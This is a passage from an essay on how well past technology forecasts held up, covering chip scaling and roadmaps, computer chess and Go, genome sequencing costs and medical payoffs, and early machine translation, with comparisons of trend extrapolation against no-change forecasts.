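In the 1970s Robert Dennard of IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage together affects its speed and power. If both are reduced to 0.7 of their previous values, the transistor occupies half the area and switches about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is proportional to CV²f, where C is capacitance, V voltage and f switching frequency, so power is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about one half. Because power and area both halve, the heat per square centimetre stays the same. Engineers could therefore double the number of transistors on a chip and run them faster without making the chip hotter.

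Smaller transistors were also cheaper. Finished silicon cost roughly a billion dollars an acre for decades, so halving a transistor's area roughly halved its price. IEEE Spectrum gives three reasons for the steady price of silicon. The share of chips that worked rose from about 20% to between 80 and 90%, wafers got larger, and the machines that print circuit patterns became 100 times as expensive but 100 times as fast. Transistor and memory prices fell so regularly that researchers later used them in hindcasts. People also found new uses for the cheaper components, and the sales paid for the next generation of factories.

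### How many computers a country would need

Early estimates of demand for computers were far too low. Lord Bowden, who joined the British computer maker Ferranti in 1950, said he asked the physicist Douglas Hartree about the market. Hartree, who probably had more experience of large calculating machines than anyone else in Britain, told him that three computers then being built in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations the country would ever need. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) reproduces the story from a lecture Bowden gave in 1969. Bowden was recalling a conversation from nearly twenty years earlier, but he added that Hartree used to tell the story at his own expense.

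Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, report a similar forecast to Hartree's: Turing's employers at the National Physical Laboratory expected his machine to meet the computing needs of "the whole country". Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, confirms that the American computer pioneer Howard Aiken once said one or two computers would be enough, but finds that he meant one special kind of use, which makes his remark weaker evidence.

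Hartree was presumably thinking of the calculations that scientists already did, and three machines may well have been enough for those. He did not foresee the new uses people would find for computers once computing became cheap. Trend extrapolation would have helped little in 1950, because there was no record of computer sales to extend. By 1967 forecasters could draw on more than fifteen years of commercial computing, and their computing forecasts later scored well.

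### The repeated end of miniaturisation

Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, a process called optical lithography. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts had been confidently predicting its obsolescence since 1977. They used a formula from optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the optics and on the light-sensitive coating. Experts took k to be 1 and the largest usable aperture to be about 0.167. They thought the shortest practical wavelength was 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). That gives a limit of 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 micrometres.

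They limited the lens's aperture because a larger one, although it makes the image sharper, reduces the depth over which the image stays in focus. That depth is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chip makers wanted it to be at least three times the smallest feature, and with k = 1 the formulas for depth and feature size then cap the aperture at 0.5/3, or 0.167.

The formulas were correct, but the numbers in them changed. Lens makers built much larger lenses, chip makers learned to work with less depth of focus, and better coatings reduced k to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement for optical lithography within three or four years. Henderson argues that people in the industry treated current performance as an absolute limit because they had stopped examining the assumptions behind it. The mistake cost IBM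 alone over a billion dollars, which it spent on X-ray lithography, a technology that never replaced optical lithography.

Chip makers used ordinary ultraviolet light for their most advanced products until about 2019. Its successor, extreme ultraviolet lithography, had been expected as early as 2004. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* records that by 2008 lithographers were joking that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson says he has disputed 38 such announcements and been right every time. Moore himself admitted in 1995 that he had once expected optics to fail at one micrometre, and then doubted that they could get past 0.18.

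Both approaches went wrong on the size of wafers. Around 1959 Moore concluded that wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch would yield no working devices, because crystal quality fell off so quickly. In 1975 he expected wafers to keep growing at their past rate. A colleague later calculated that this would have made them 57 inches wide by 2000. The largest wafers in production today are about 12 inches wide, so the forecast from present capabilities was too low by a factor of 16, and the extrapolation was too high by a factor of nearly 5.

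### Clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. It had been doubling about every two years when chip makers and their suppliers published projections to 2016 in their joint plan, the 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces these projections. The table compares them with simpler forecasts from the same starting point and with the rated speed of Intel's fastest desktop chips.

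| Year | No change (GHz) | 2001 roadmap (GHz) | Doubling every two years (GHz) | Intel's fastest desktop chip (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 1.7 | 11.5 | 38 | 3.6 |
| 2016 | 1.7 | 28.8 | 305 | 4.0 |

By 2010 the no-change forecast was more accurate than the roadmap, and by 2016 the roadmap was too high by a factor of seven. Like Moore in 1975, its planners had split the old trend into causes and removed one that was running out. About half of the past gains had come from giving the processor less to do in each step, and the planners knew that this could not continue. But they still assumed that transistors themselves would get 17% faster every year.

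Dennard's rule stopped holding instead. Very small transistors leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage makes the leakage worse, so engineers had to stop lowering it. If the voltage stays fixed while dimensions shrink to 0.7 and the clock runs 1.4 times as fast, each transistor uses about as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them to put several processors on one chip.

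Some engineers foresaw the problem. In *Clock Rate versus IPC*, a conference paper from 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues modelled wires and transistors at smaller sizes and concluded that slower gains in clock speed would hold back conventional processors. Kahng's own slides from 2002 list power as a severe difficulty. Yet *Clocking multi GHz systems*, written when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, still predicted 10 GHz within five years.

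Projections were also mixed with data. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses measurements for 1976 to 1999 and roadmap projections for 2001 to 2016. Anyone who read it as a record of past progress would have counted fifteen years of forecasts as evidence for the trend.

### Did the roadmaps make the trend come true?

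The American semiconductor industry drew up its first national roadmap in 1992. ITRS (2001) describes these early plans as useful guidance for suppliers and "clear targets" for researchers. The plans included requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, which the planners called "red bricks". When people use a forecast as a schedule, it becomes partly a cause of the result, because a product is more likely to appear on time if a lens maker, a chemical supplier and a chip designer all prepare for it in the same year.

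Moore believed that awareness of the trend had sped it up. Once companies recognised that a new generation arrived every three years, they tried to get ahead of their competitors by moving to a new one every two years. In 1994 the roadmap still assumed three years.

But components had doubled yearly for six years before Moore published anything, and for nearly three decades the industry had no national roadmap. Clock speeds are even stronger evidence that a target isn't enough. The roadmap set targets for them as well as for transistor sizes, and the same companies had every reason to meet both, but clock speeds stalled because transistors leaked current. Coordination could only speed up work that was physically possible and worth paying for.

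Using a roadmap as a target also makes it a worse forecast. Kahng writes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the planners accepted a power limit of 130 watts per chip in 2007 and cut projected clock growth to 8% a year, and later to a likely 4%. Actual speeds were already visibly flattening in 2007, but the planners rejected a projection of zero growth because they feared it "would stall device and circuit innovation" needed for other products.

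### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Transistor counts are still rising. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, a leading AI chip of 2025, has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, or 104 billion on each. Doubling every two years from the 32,000 components of 1975 would have given about a trillion by 2025. That is ten times too high for a single piece of silicon, but over fifty years the difference is only between a doubling time of 2.3 years and one of 2 years. Clock speeds have risen slowly, to about 6 GHz in short bursts on the fastest desktop chips.

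The shrinking of transistors has slowed much more. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025 and advertises about 15% more transistors per unit of area than in the previous generation. A new generation used to fit twice as many. Manufacturers now get much of the growth in transistor counts by joining several pieces of silicon together.

The cost of a transistor has not followed the same trend as the number of transistors per chip. IEEE Spectrum suggested in 2015 that transistor prices might soon stop falling, and at about the same time the analyst Linley Gwennap, quoted in The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, said that Moore's law was over "from an economic standpoint". Press reports put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at roughly $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for the previous generation. If those figures are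 right, a transistor on the newest chips costs more than before. Moore originally measured the number of components at the lowest cost per component, so his trend may have ended by that measure even though the better-known trend in transistors per chip continues.

Moore had expected money to become a limit. In 1995 he extrapolated the chip industry's share of world output from 0.1% in 1986 to 1% in 2005, 10% in 2025 and 100% by mid-century. He did this to show that growth had to slow, and said that a share much above 1% would surprise him. Chip sales in 2025 were about $790 billion, or roughly 0.7% of world output.

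### Chess

Games provide clear milestones. In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He and Allen Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They argued that machines could already think, learn and create, and that these abilities would increase rapidly, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They predicted this rapid increase without having measured any past progress. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon also predicted in the talk that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs within ten years, and the talk drew heavy criticism.

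The chess forecast was off by thirty years. AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI predictions, notes that the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

The Scottish chess master David Levy, a sceptic, made a more accurate forecast over a similar period. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, but his forecast would have failed without the time limit, because he lost all four games to the program Deep Thought in 1989.

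By then forecasters could measure a trend in computers' chess ratings. Ratings are calculated from results, and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 76% of the points in their games. The program Mac Hack had a rating of about 1,500 in 1967, and Belle had about 2,250 in 1983, a gain of 47 points a year. The best human players were rated about 2,800, so a forecaster extending this trend in 1983 would have expected a computer to catch up in about 1995. Kurzweil made a similar extrapolation in 1990 and predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998. That year, the team behind Deep Thought estimated that it might happen as early as 1992.

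Extrapolation worked well for computer chess partly because the milestone was a point on the same scale used to measure progress. Programs also improved steadily as faster computers let them look further ahead. Even so, the exact year depended on a few games. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in 1996, and he lost the 1997 match by only 3½ to 2½.

### Go

Go seemed much harder for computers than chess. A player has around 250 possible moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and programmers had no simple way to calculate who was ahead. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that it might take ten years, but said he did not like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat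 the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

Go also had a trend to extrapolate. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and programs had been beating professionals with fewer of them over time. They needed nine stones in August 2008 and four in March 2012, which extrapolates to an even game in early 2015. But Crazy Stone still needed four to beat a professional in March 2014, and including that result would have moved the date to late 2018. Three games against different opponents are weak evidence, and beating an average professional is easier than beating Lee. Still, both dates are earlier than Coulom's guess and far earlier than Hut's.

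AlphaGo reached professional strength through a change in method rather than by continuing the trend. Its developers trained neural networks on expert games and on games the program played against itself, and combined them with the search methods that earlier programs used. AlphaGo could give Crazy Stone a four-stone start and still win 77% of their games. This one program closed the whole remaining gap to professional play, which had been about four stones.

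## Forecasts of the cost and uses of genome sequencing

A change of method broke the trend in the cost of reading DNA, much as AlphaGo did in computer Go. A public institute was recording the cost every few months, so we can calculate what each approach would have forecast just before and just after the break.

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and sequencing means working out their order. The machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred bases at a time, so laboratories broke the DNA into overlapping fragments, read each one, and used the overlaps to reconstruct the full sequence.

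### The fifteen-year plan and its critics

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to sequence the human genome and make the result public. The first US plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, took effect on 1 October 1990. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's copy, the plan budgeted about $200 million a year for about fifteen years. The project would cost about $3 billion, or roughly a dollar a base, and finish in 2005.

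Earlier estimates had varied widely. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that in 1985 sequencing the human genome was expected to cost about $100 million and take ten to twenty years. The Human Genome Project took thirteen years and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, including maps, new technology and the genomes of other organisms. The 1985 estimate was right about the time but far too low on the cost, while the 1990 plan was nearly right on both.

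The best-known doubt about the schedule came from the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, who estimated in the mid-1980s that sequencing the human genome would take 100 years. He in effect assumed that sequencing would get no faster. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, his estimate would have been about right if the technology had stayed at its 1985 level.

Most critics in 1990 argued that the project was not worth doing, rather than that it was impossible. In a protest letter to colleagues, *The human genome project* (1990), the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner complained mainly that the money would be better spent on a thousand small grants. But he also asked how anyone knew the work would take only fifteen years, and what people could say if the scientists then announced that they were half finished. Letters supporting his protest reached NIH from the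 Berkeley graduate student Altmann (1990) and many others, and mostly repeated the complaints about money, tedium and "junk" DNA.

### One per cent at half time

A popular story about the project's midpoint differs a little from the record of finished sequence. Kurzweil (2007) says that seven and a half years into the fifteen-year project, sceptics felt vindicated because scientists had finished only 1% of the genome. Seven doublings turn 1% into 100%, and he says this is what happened. Fortune repeats the story but puts the 1% at seven years.

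| Date | Finished human sequence (million bases) | Share of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | about 40 | 1.3% |
| November 1997 | 80 | 2.7% |
| October 1998 | 180 | 6% |
| September 1999 | 429 | 14% |
| March 2000 | 571 | 19% |
| May 2004 | 2,851 | 95% |

The 1997 figures are from JASON (1997), a group of scientists who advise the US government. The 1999 figure is from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 1999), which led NIH's part of the project. The last two figures are from a tally by the biologist Jared Roach, in Strategic Genomics' *Methods* and *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*

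The midpoint was April 1998, when the share finished was probably about 4%. The project had passed the 1% mark over a year earlier. Another version of the story says that 2% was finished after ten years, but the actual share was at least nine times that.

Kurzweil doesn't name any critic who despaired at the midpoint, and people close to the work had mixed opinions. JASON found it "sobering" that finishing by 2005 would require sequencing an average of 400 million bases a year, when the world's capacity was about 100 million. It reported that most observers thought this would take significant advances in technology. But in *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (1998), two of the main laboratories were confident of finishing by 2005, and that October the project's leaders brought the deadline forward to 2003.

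A small bet shows more precisely what two insiders expected. In 1998 Roach and a colleague, Trey Ideker, agreed that Ideker would pay $1 if the databases held less than 2.6 billion finished bases at the end of 2005, and Roach would pay $3 if they held more than 2.8 billion. According to Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete?*, the terms approximated their shared view of the odds. If the bet was fair, they thought the low outcome was three times as likely as the high one. The final count was about 2.86 billion, and Roach paid.

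Trend extrapolation would have done well here, although the answer depended on the curve. Laboratories had added 40 million bases in the six months to November 1997. At that constant pace they would have finished in 2034. Doubling every year gives early 2003, and the project announced completion in April 2003. Doubling every six months, as the total had just done, gives mid-2000. That is almost three years too early for the finished sequence, though it happens to be when the project announced a rough draft. (Researchers filled the last gaps only in 2022, so the date also depends on the meaning of "complete".)

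Kurzweil is therefore right that linear forecasts would have been badly wrong. But the growth in finished sequence came partly from rising budgets, and that part could last only as long as budgets kept rising. The budgets that Wetterstrand and LoTempio list for NHGRI's sequencing centres total $23 million in 1996 and $150 million in 2000, more than six times as much. The cost per finished base also fell. JASON put the lowest cost in 1997 at 50 cents, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* gives less than 9 cents for November 2002, a fall of roughly 29% a year.

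Competition also sped up the project. In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter's company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome privately. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the public project probably would not have finished so early without this competition, or without the automated machines that both sides used. The public laboratories had aimed to sequence 500 million bases a year at under 25 cents each. By late 2002 they were sequencing nearly three times as many, at just over a third of the target cost per base.

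### The cost of a genome since 2001

NHGRI began collecting cost data from its sequencing centres in 2001. The figures below are from Wetterstrand and LoTempio, and the last one is calculated from the cost per million bases.

| Date | Cost per genome | Average fall per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.15 million | 35% |
| January 2012 | $7,666 | 80% |
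| April 2015 | $4,211 | 17% |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | (70% in six months) |
| May 2022 | about $540 | 12% |

NHGRI estimated these costs by multiplying what the centres reported paying per million bases of raw sequence, from any organism, by the amount of raw sequence that a human genome would need. It assumed that the older machines' long reads had to cover each base six times on average, so a genome needed 6 × 3,000 = 18,000 million bases. The newer machines' short reads are harder to place, so from April 2008 it assumed thirty times, or 90,000 million bases. Because of this change, the cost per genome in the table fell less than the raw cost per base, which fell by a factor of about 4,400 between October 2007 and January 2012.

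In other ways the series makes sequencing look cheaper than it was. According to NHGRI, the costs include labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, but leave out quality control, project management and most of the analysis. For October 2005 the series gives a cost of $13.8 million for a human-sized genome, while the whole project to sequence the dog genome, which is similar in size and came out that year, cost about $30 million. The figures since 2008 are also for a different product, because they assume that scientists can compare new fragments with a finished human genome, which the Human Genome Project had already paid for.

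### Forecasting from 2007 and from 2012

In October 2007, a forecaster had six years of data showing that the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen steadily, by 35% a year. By January 2012, the cost had fallen 78% a year over the previous four years, from $3.06 million to $7,666. The table compares an extension of each trend with a no-change forecast made on the same date.

| Forecast made in | For | No change | Recent trend | NHGRI's figure |
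|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | January 2012 | $7.15 million | $1.17 million | $7,666 |
| October 2007 | October 2015 | $7.15 million | $237,000 | $1,245 |
| October 2007 | May 2022 | $7.15 million | $14,400 | about $540 |
| January 2012 | January 2015 | $7,666 | $86 | $3,970 |
| January 2012 | October 2015 | $7,666 | $28 | $1,245 |
| January 2012 | May 2022 | $7,666 | 0.15 cents | about $540 |

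In 2007, extrapolating the trend in sequencing costs gave a far too pessimistic forecast, but a better one than assuming no change. For January 2012, the trend forecast was too high by a factor of about 150, and the no-change forecast by a factor of more than 900. The trend would have put the $1,000 genome in 2028, about nine years after NHGRI's figure fell below $1,000 and stayed there.

For forecasts made in 2012, extending the trend was much less accurate than assuming no change. The trend forecast for 2015 was too low by a factor of 46, while the no-change forecast was too high by a factor of 1.9. For 2022, the trend forecast was too low by a factor of about 370,000, and the no-change forecast was too high by a factor of 14. The trend put the cost of a genome in 2022 at an absurd seventh of a cent. A sensible forecaster would have stopped extending the trend well before then, but the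 rule doesn't specify when to stop.

A forecaster in 2012 could have done better than either by treating the plunge as a single event and going back to the older rate. A fall of 35% a year from January 2012 gives $94 for May 2022, which is too low by a factor of 5.7. But the forecaster would have needed a reason to think the newer rate was temporary, even though it had lasted four years. Farmer and Lafond later estimated that sequencing costs were unusually volatile, but hardly any of that volatility was visible in the data to 2007.

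### Why the trend broke twice

Sanger sequencing, the method in use until 2007, needs a separate thin glass tube for each DNA fragment, and the largest common machines had 96. The newer machines fix millions of fragments to a surface, add bases to them in cycles, and photograph the surface after each cycle. The reads are much shorter, but all the fragments share the cost of the chemicals and the camera. Manufacturers could keep cutting the cost per base by lengthening the reads and packing fragments more densely, much as chip makers did with transistors.

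Nobody could have foreseen this from the price series alone, because NHGRI left the new machines out of it until January 2008. People who looked at the machines had a better chance. JASON concluded in 1997 that laboratories would eventually have to replace the Sanger method, although no alternative was yet mature. In 2004 NHGRI began funding new methods, with targets of $100,000 per genome in five years and $1,000 in ten. Extending the 2001–2004 trend would have given about $1.3 million for October 2009. The actual figure was $70,333, so the five-year target was much closer. The actual cost after ten years was nearly six times the target, but the target was still closer than the trend. These targets were not quite forecasts, however, and NHGRI was paying people to meet them. By May 2007 one of the new firms, 454 Life Sciences, had sequenced James Watson's genome for about $1 million, when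 the figure in NHGRI's series was still $9 million.

Weaker competition probably explains part of the later slowdown. Three rival systems were on sale in 2008, but Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that one company, Illumina, soon produced most of the sequence data, and NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the other two systems at the start of 2013. A dominant seller has less reason to pass on its savings. But the easiest technical gains had also been made by then, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much each contributed. Even with Illumina dominant, costs fell by two-thirds between April and July 2015, when the centres started using its HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry as earlier machines but ran many in parallel.

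### List prices and full costs

Illumina announced the $1,000 genome in January 2014, when it launched the X Ten sequencing system. NHGRI's figure for the cost per genome that month was $4,008, and it did not stay below $1,000 until 2019. Companies usually quote the cost of running a machine at full capacity, which few laboratories manage.

The difference matters more now because NHGRI's series stops in May 2022, as Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* shows. The personal web page *Sequencing Costs* (2025) gives about $3 per billion bases on most up-to-date machines in August 2025. At thirtyfold coverage that is about $270 per genome, half of NHGRI's last figure, but it excludes the cost of preparing samples. Complete Genomics, which sells sequencing machines, advertises a genome for under $100 in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024).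 Sequencing has clearly become cheaper since 2022, with new competitors and the expiry of some of Illumina's patents, but it is uncertain how much the cost has fallen on NHGRI's definition.

### What cheap genomes did for medicine

At the announcement of the draft genome in June 2000, President Clinton said that genome science would "have a real impact on all of our lives". In 2001 Francis Collins, then head of the National Human Genome Research Institute, and the geneticist Victor McKusick expected that predictive tests would be available for as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010, and that gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness would be on sale by 2020.

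The forecast for 2010 came true in a narrow sense, since companies were by then selling tests for dozens of conditions, but doctors could do little with the results. In *A genome story*, written for the tenth anniversary, Collins said that researchers had found hundreds of variants linked to common diseases, but that most had rather weak effects. A variant that raises someone's risk from 10% to 12%, for example, has a real effect but is of almost no use for treating that person.

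Other assessments were harsher. Fortune's *The great DNA letdown* (2010) reported that, according to leading scientists, the health results had not lived up to the hype. Nicholas Wade of the New York Times, quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, wrote that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in the search for the roots of common disease. Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* objects that neither Clinton nor the scientists had promised magical cures by 2010. That is fair to the scientists' more careful statements, but Clinton had also said the genome would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases. Although medicine was behind the forecast, the cost of sequencing had fallen much faster than expected. When Fortune's article appeared in April 2010, a genome cost $31,512, about an eightieth of what the 2001–2007 trend implied.

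Sequencing was only one step toward a treatment. It produced a large amount of data that researchers still had to understand (Medical Xpress, 2010). They had to work out what a variant does, find a drug that changes it, and test the drug on patients, which commonly takes ten years or more in all. Cheaper sequencing did not shorten the clinical trials. A forecast of no change in the number of new medicines each year would have been fairly accurate for the decade, since the US Food and Drug Administration approved 27 new drugs in 2000 and 21 in 2010.

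When cost was the main obstacle to a use of sequencing, the benefit came soon after prices fell. In 2011 a company began selling a prenatal test for Down's syndrome that counts millions of DNA fragments in the mother's blood. Counting that many fragments would have been far too expensive with the Sanger method, but it became affordable within four years of the switch to new machines.

Some of the project's critics had foreseen the delay by looking at diseases whose genes scientists already knew. Rechsteiner pointed out in 1990 that scientists had known the structure of the RAS protein, which drives many cancers, for several years without it leading to a treatment. The first drug to target it directly reached patients in 2021. Another opponent, a biologist at the University of Idaho, noted that scientists had known the sickle cell gene for over twenty years and still had no cure. Regulators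 approved Casgevy, the first gene-editing treatment for the disease, in late 2023. Its US list price was $2.2 million.

The same critics were wrong about the value of the sequence. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease by disabling a genetic switch, so that patients make the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth. It leaves the sickle cell gene itself unrepaired. Researchers found the switch after comparing variants across many people's genomes, which depended on the Human Genome Project. The switch lies in the part of the genome dismissed as junk in the letter from Idaho.

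## Forecasts of machine translation

Machine translation, the use of computers to translate between human languages, had no widely used automatic measure of quality until 2002, almost fifty years after its first public demonstration. Its early forecasters therefore argued mostly from what the machines could and could not do, whereas genome forecasters could extend a public record of costs.

### The 1954 demonstration

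On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed each sentence in Latin letters, and the machine printed lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a tiny system, with a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings that each had at most two English equivalents. The computer used six rules to choose between equivalents or swap neighbouring words. For example, the stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", so a code on the stem made the computer check the ending to choose between them. The team had picked about 60 sentences, mostly about chemistry and with no negatives or questions, and had written many of the codes to suit particular sentences.

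Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating in important fields of several languages. IBM planned a special translating machine for about the same date, by which time the Georgetown scholars expected to have finished the "literary" side of the system, according to a press text in Hutchins (1994). A newspaper also reported Dostert's estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the vocabulary of the 1954 demonstration with only 17 times the rules.

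None of this rested on a measured trend, because Dostert had only one result, on sentences chosen in advance. Neil Macdonald, who described the system for a computing magazine, called it a "Kitty Hawk" flight and warned that a vast amount of work remained. The comparison was too generous, since the Wrights developed their 1903 machine into one that flew 24 miles, whereas the Georgetown group abandoned the demonstration's methods within months of getting money for a full-scale project in 1956. A forecast of no change would have been right for 1959, when nobody could yet produce good machine translations of ordinary Russian articles without a human editor.

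In the 1950s, the trend people could measure in machine translation was the growth in effort. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel estimated that the field had grown from the equivalent of three full-time researchers in 1952 to between 200 and 250 in 1958, and that annual spending had risen from about $10,000 to $3 million. But a 300-fold increase in spending doesn't show how hard the remaining problems are.

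### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel had been one of those three researchers. After visiting nearly all the main American groups in 1958, he concluded that fully automatic translation as good as a human translator's was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". His argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) uses a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

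A translator into most languages has to decide whether "pen" means a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Those sizes are not given in the story or in a dictionary, and grammar doesn't help because both readings are grammatical. A program can't simply look for related words nearby, either. Bar-Hillel pointed out that a rule that picks the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" appears gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

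His colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. A person who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

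He also explained why progress looked faster than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, counting every combination of word meanings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. The count has fallen by more than 99%, but the program still has to settle the four words that no method so far can handle. Anyone who had measured progress by the number of remaining versions and extrapolated the trend would have expected success very soon.

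Bar-Hillel was more optimistic about machines working with human editors, which he thought had a serious chance of becoming a commercial reality within a few years. In 1957, Erwin Reifler of the University of Washington had expected a machine that could read printed pages within about two years. Bar-Hillel disagreed, and his best estimate was five years from 1959. Both were too early, since machines that could read almost any common typeface appeared in the mid-1970s. Bar-Hillel was more perceptive about what translation would require. He doubted that any machine unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever translate well consistently. Like Chanute in the 1890s, he had identified an obstacle that later proved decisive, although he didn't expect anyone to overcome it.

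### What ALPAC measured

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three government agencies funding machine translation research. One member, Oettinger, had already broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger 1963). The committee published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

In one experiment, the psychologist John Carroll tested six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated sentences from them for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant that a reader could grasp the general idea "only after considerable study". In another experiment, 23 translators corrected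 machine output at 8.7 words a minute on average, the same speed as when they translated from scratch. The four fastest translators were a third slower when correcting.

ALPAC also worked out when uncorrected machine output would save money:

saving = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 Russian words, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read the machine and human versions. With the committee's figures, the saving from machine translation is 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08), or 13.97 − 0.80N dollars. Machine translation therefore saved money only if no more than 17 people read the document, but one agency routinely made 175 copies.

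The formula also shows that a forecaster in 1966 could have learned little from the best trend available, the falling cost of computing. Even if machine translation had been free, the break-even point would have risen only to 27 readers. The main problem was that poor translations wasted readers' time. ALPAC assumed that they took twice as long to read, as Carroll had found. In another test it quoted, readers were only 21% slower, which puts the break-even point at about 80 readers, still well below 175.

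The committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It conceded that a sudden success was possible, but thought it very unlikely. It also saw no shortage of human translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Corrected machine translations cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators and about $22 from the Joint Publications Research Service. Bar-Hillel's partnership between machines and editors was not yet competitive either.

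One of ALPAC's comparisons was unfair. It printed recent machine translations of a Russian article on space biology next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and observed that the older translations were more readable. But the 1954 system could handle only the kinds of sentences its makers had chosen, while the later systems had to translate whatever the article contained. Anyone who inferred a trend from this comparison would have concluded, without good grounds, that machine translation was getting worse.

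Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says that the committee ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that only a few American institutions still had projects. Several projects had stopped before ALPAC reported, however, including Georgetown's, which had received no money since 1963. The forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling, much as the chip industry's roadmaps were. But researchers in Canada, Europe and Japan kept working and did not achieve human-quality translation in those decades either, so the lack of American money was probably not the main obstacle.

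### The sceptics after 10, 30 and 60 years

| Forecast | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no fully automatic translation as good as a qualified translator's | Right (1970) | Right (1990) | Right for most texts, disputed for news (2020) |
| ALPAC, 1966: no useful translation without an editor in prospect | Right for general text (1976) | Right for accurate translation, wrong for rough reading (1996) | Wrong (2026) |

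Few technology forecasts have held up for as long as Bar-Hillel's. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified translators. For thirty years, a forecast of no change would have been about as good as his, and Dostert's would have been badly wrong. Locke (1975) found that a colleague's 1966 complaint that computers could not predict meaning was still true.

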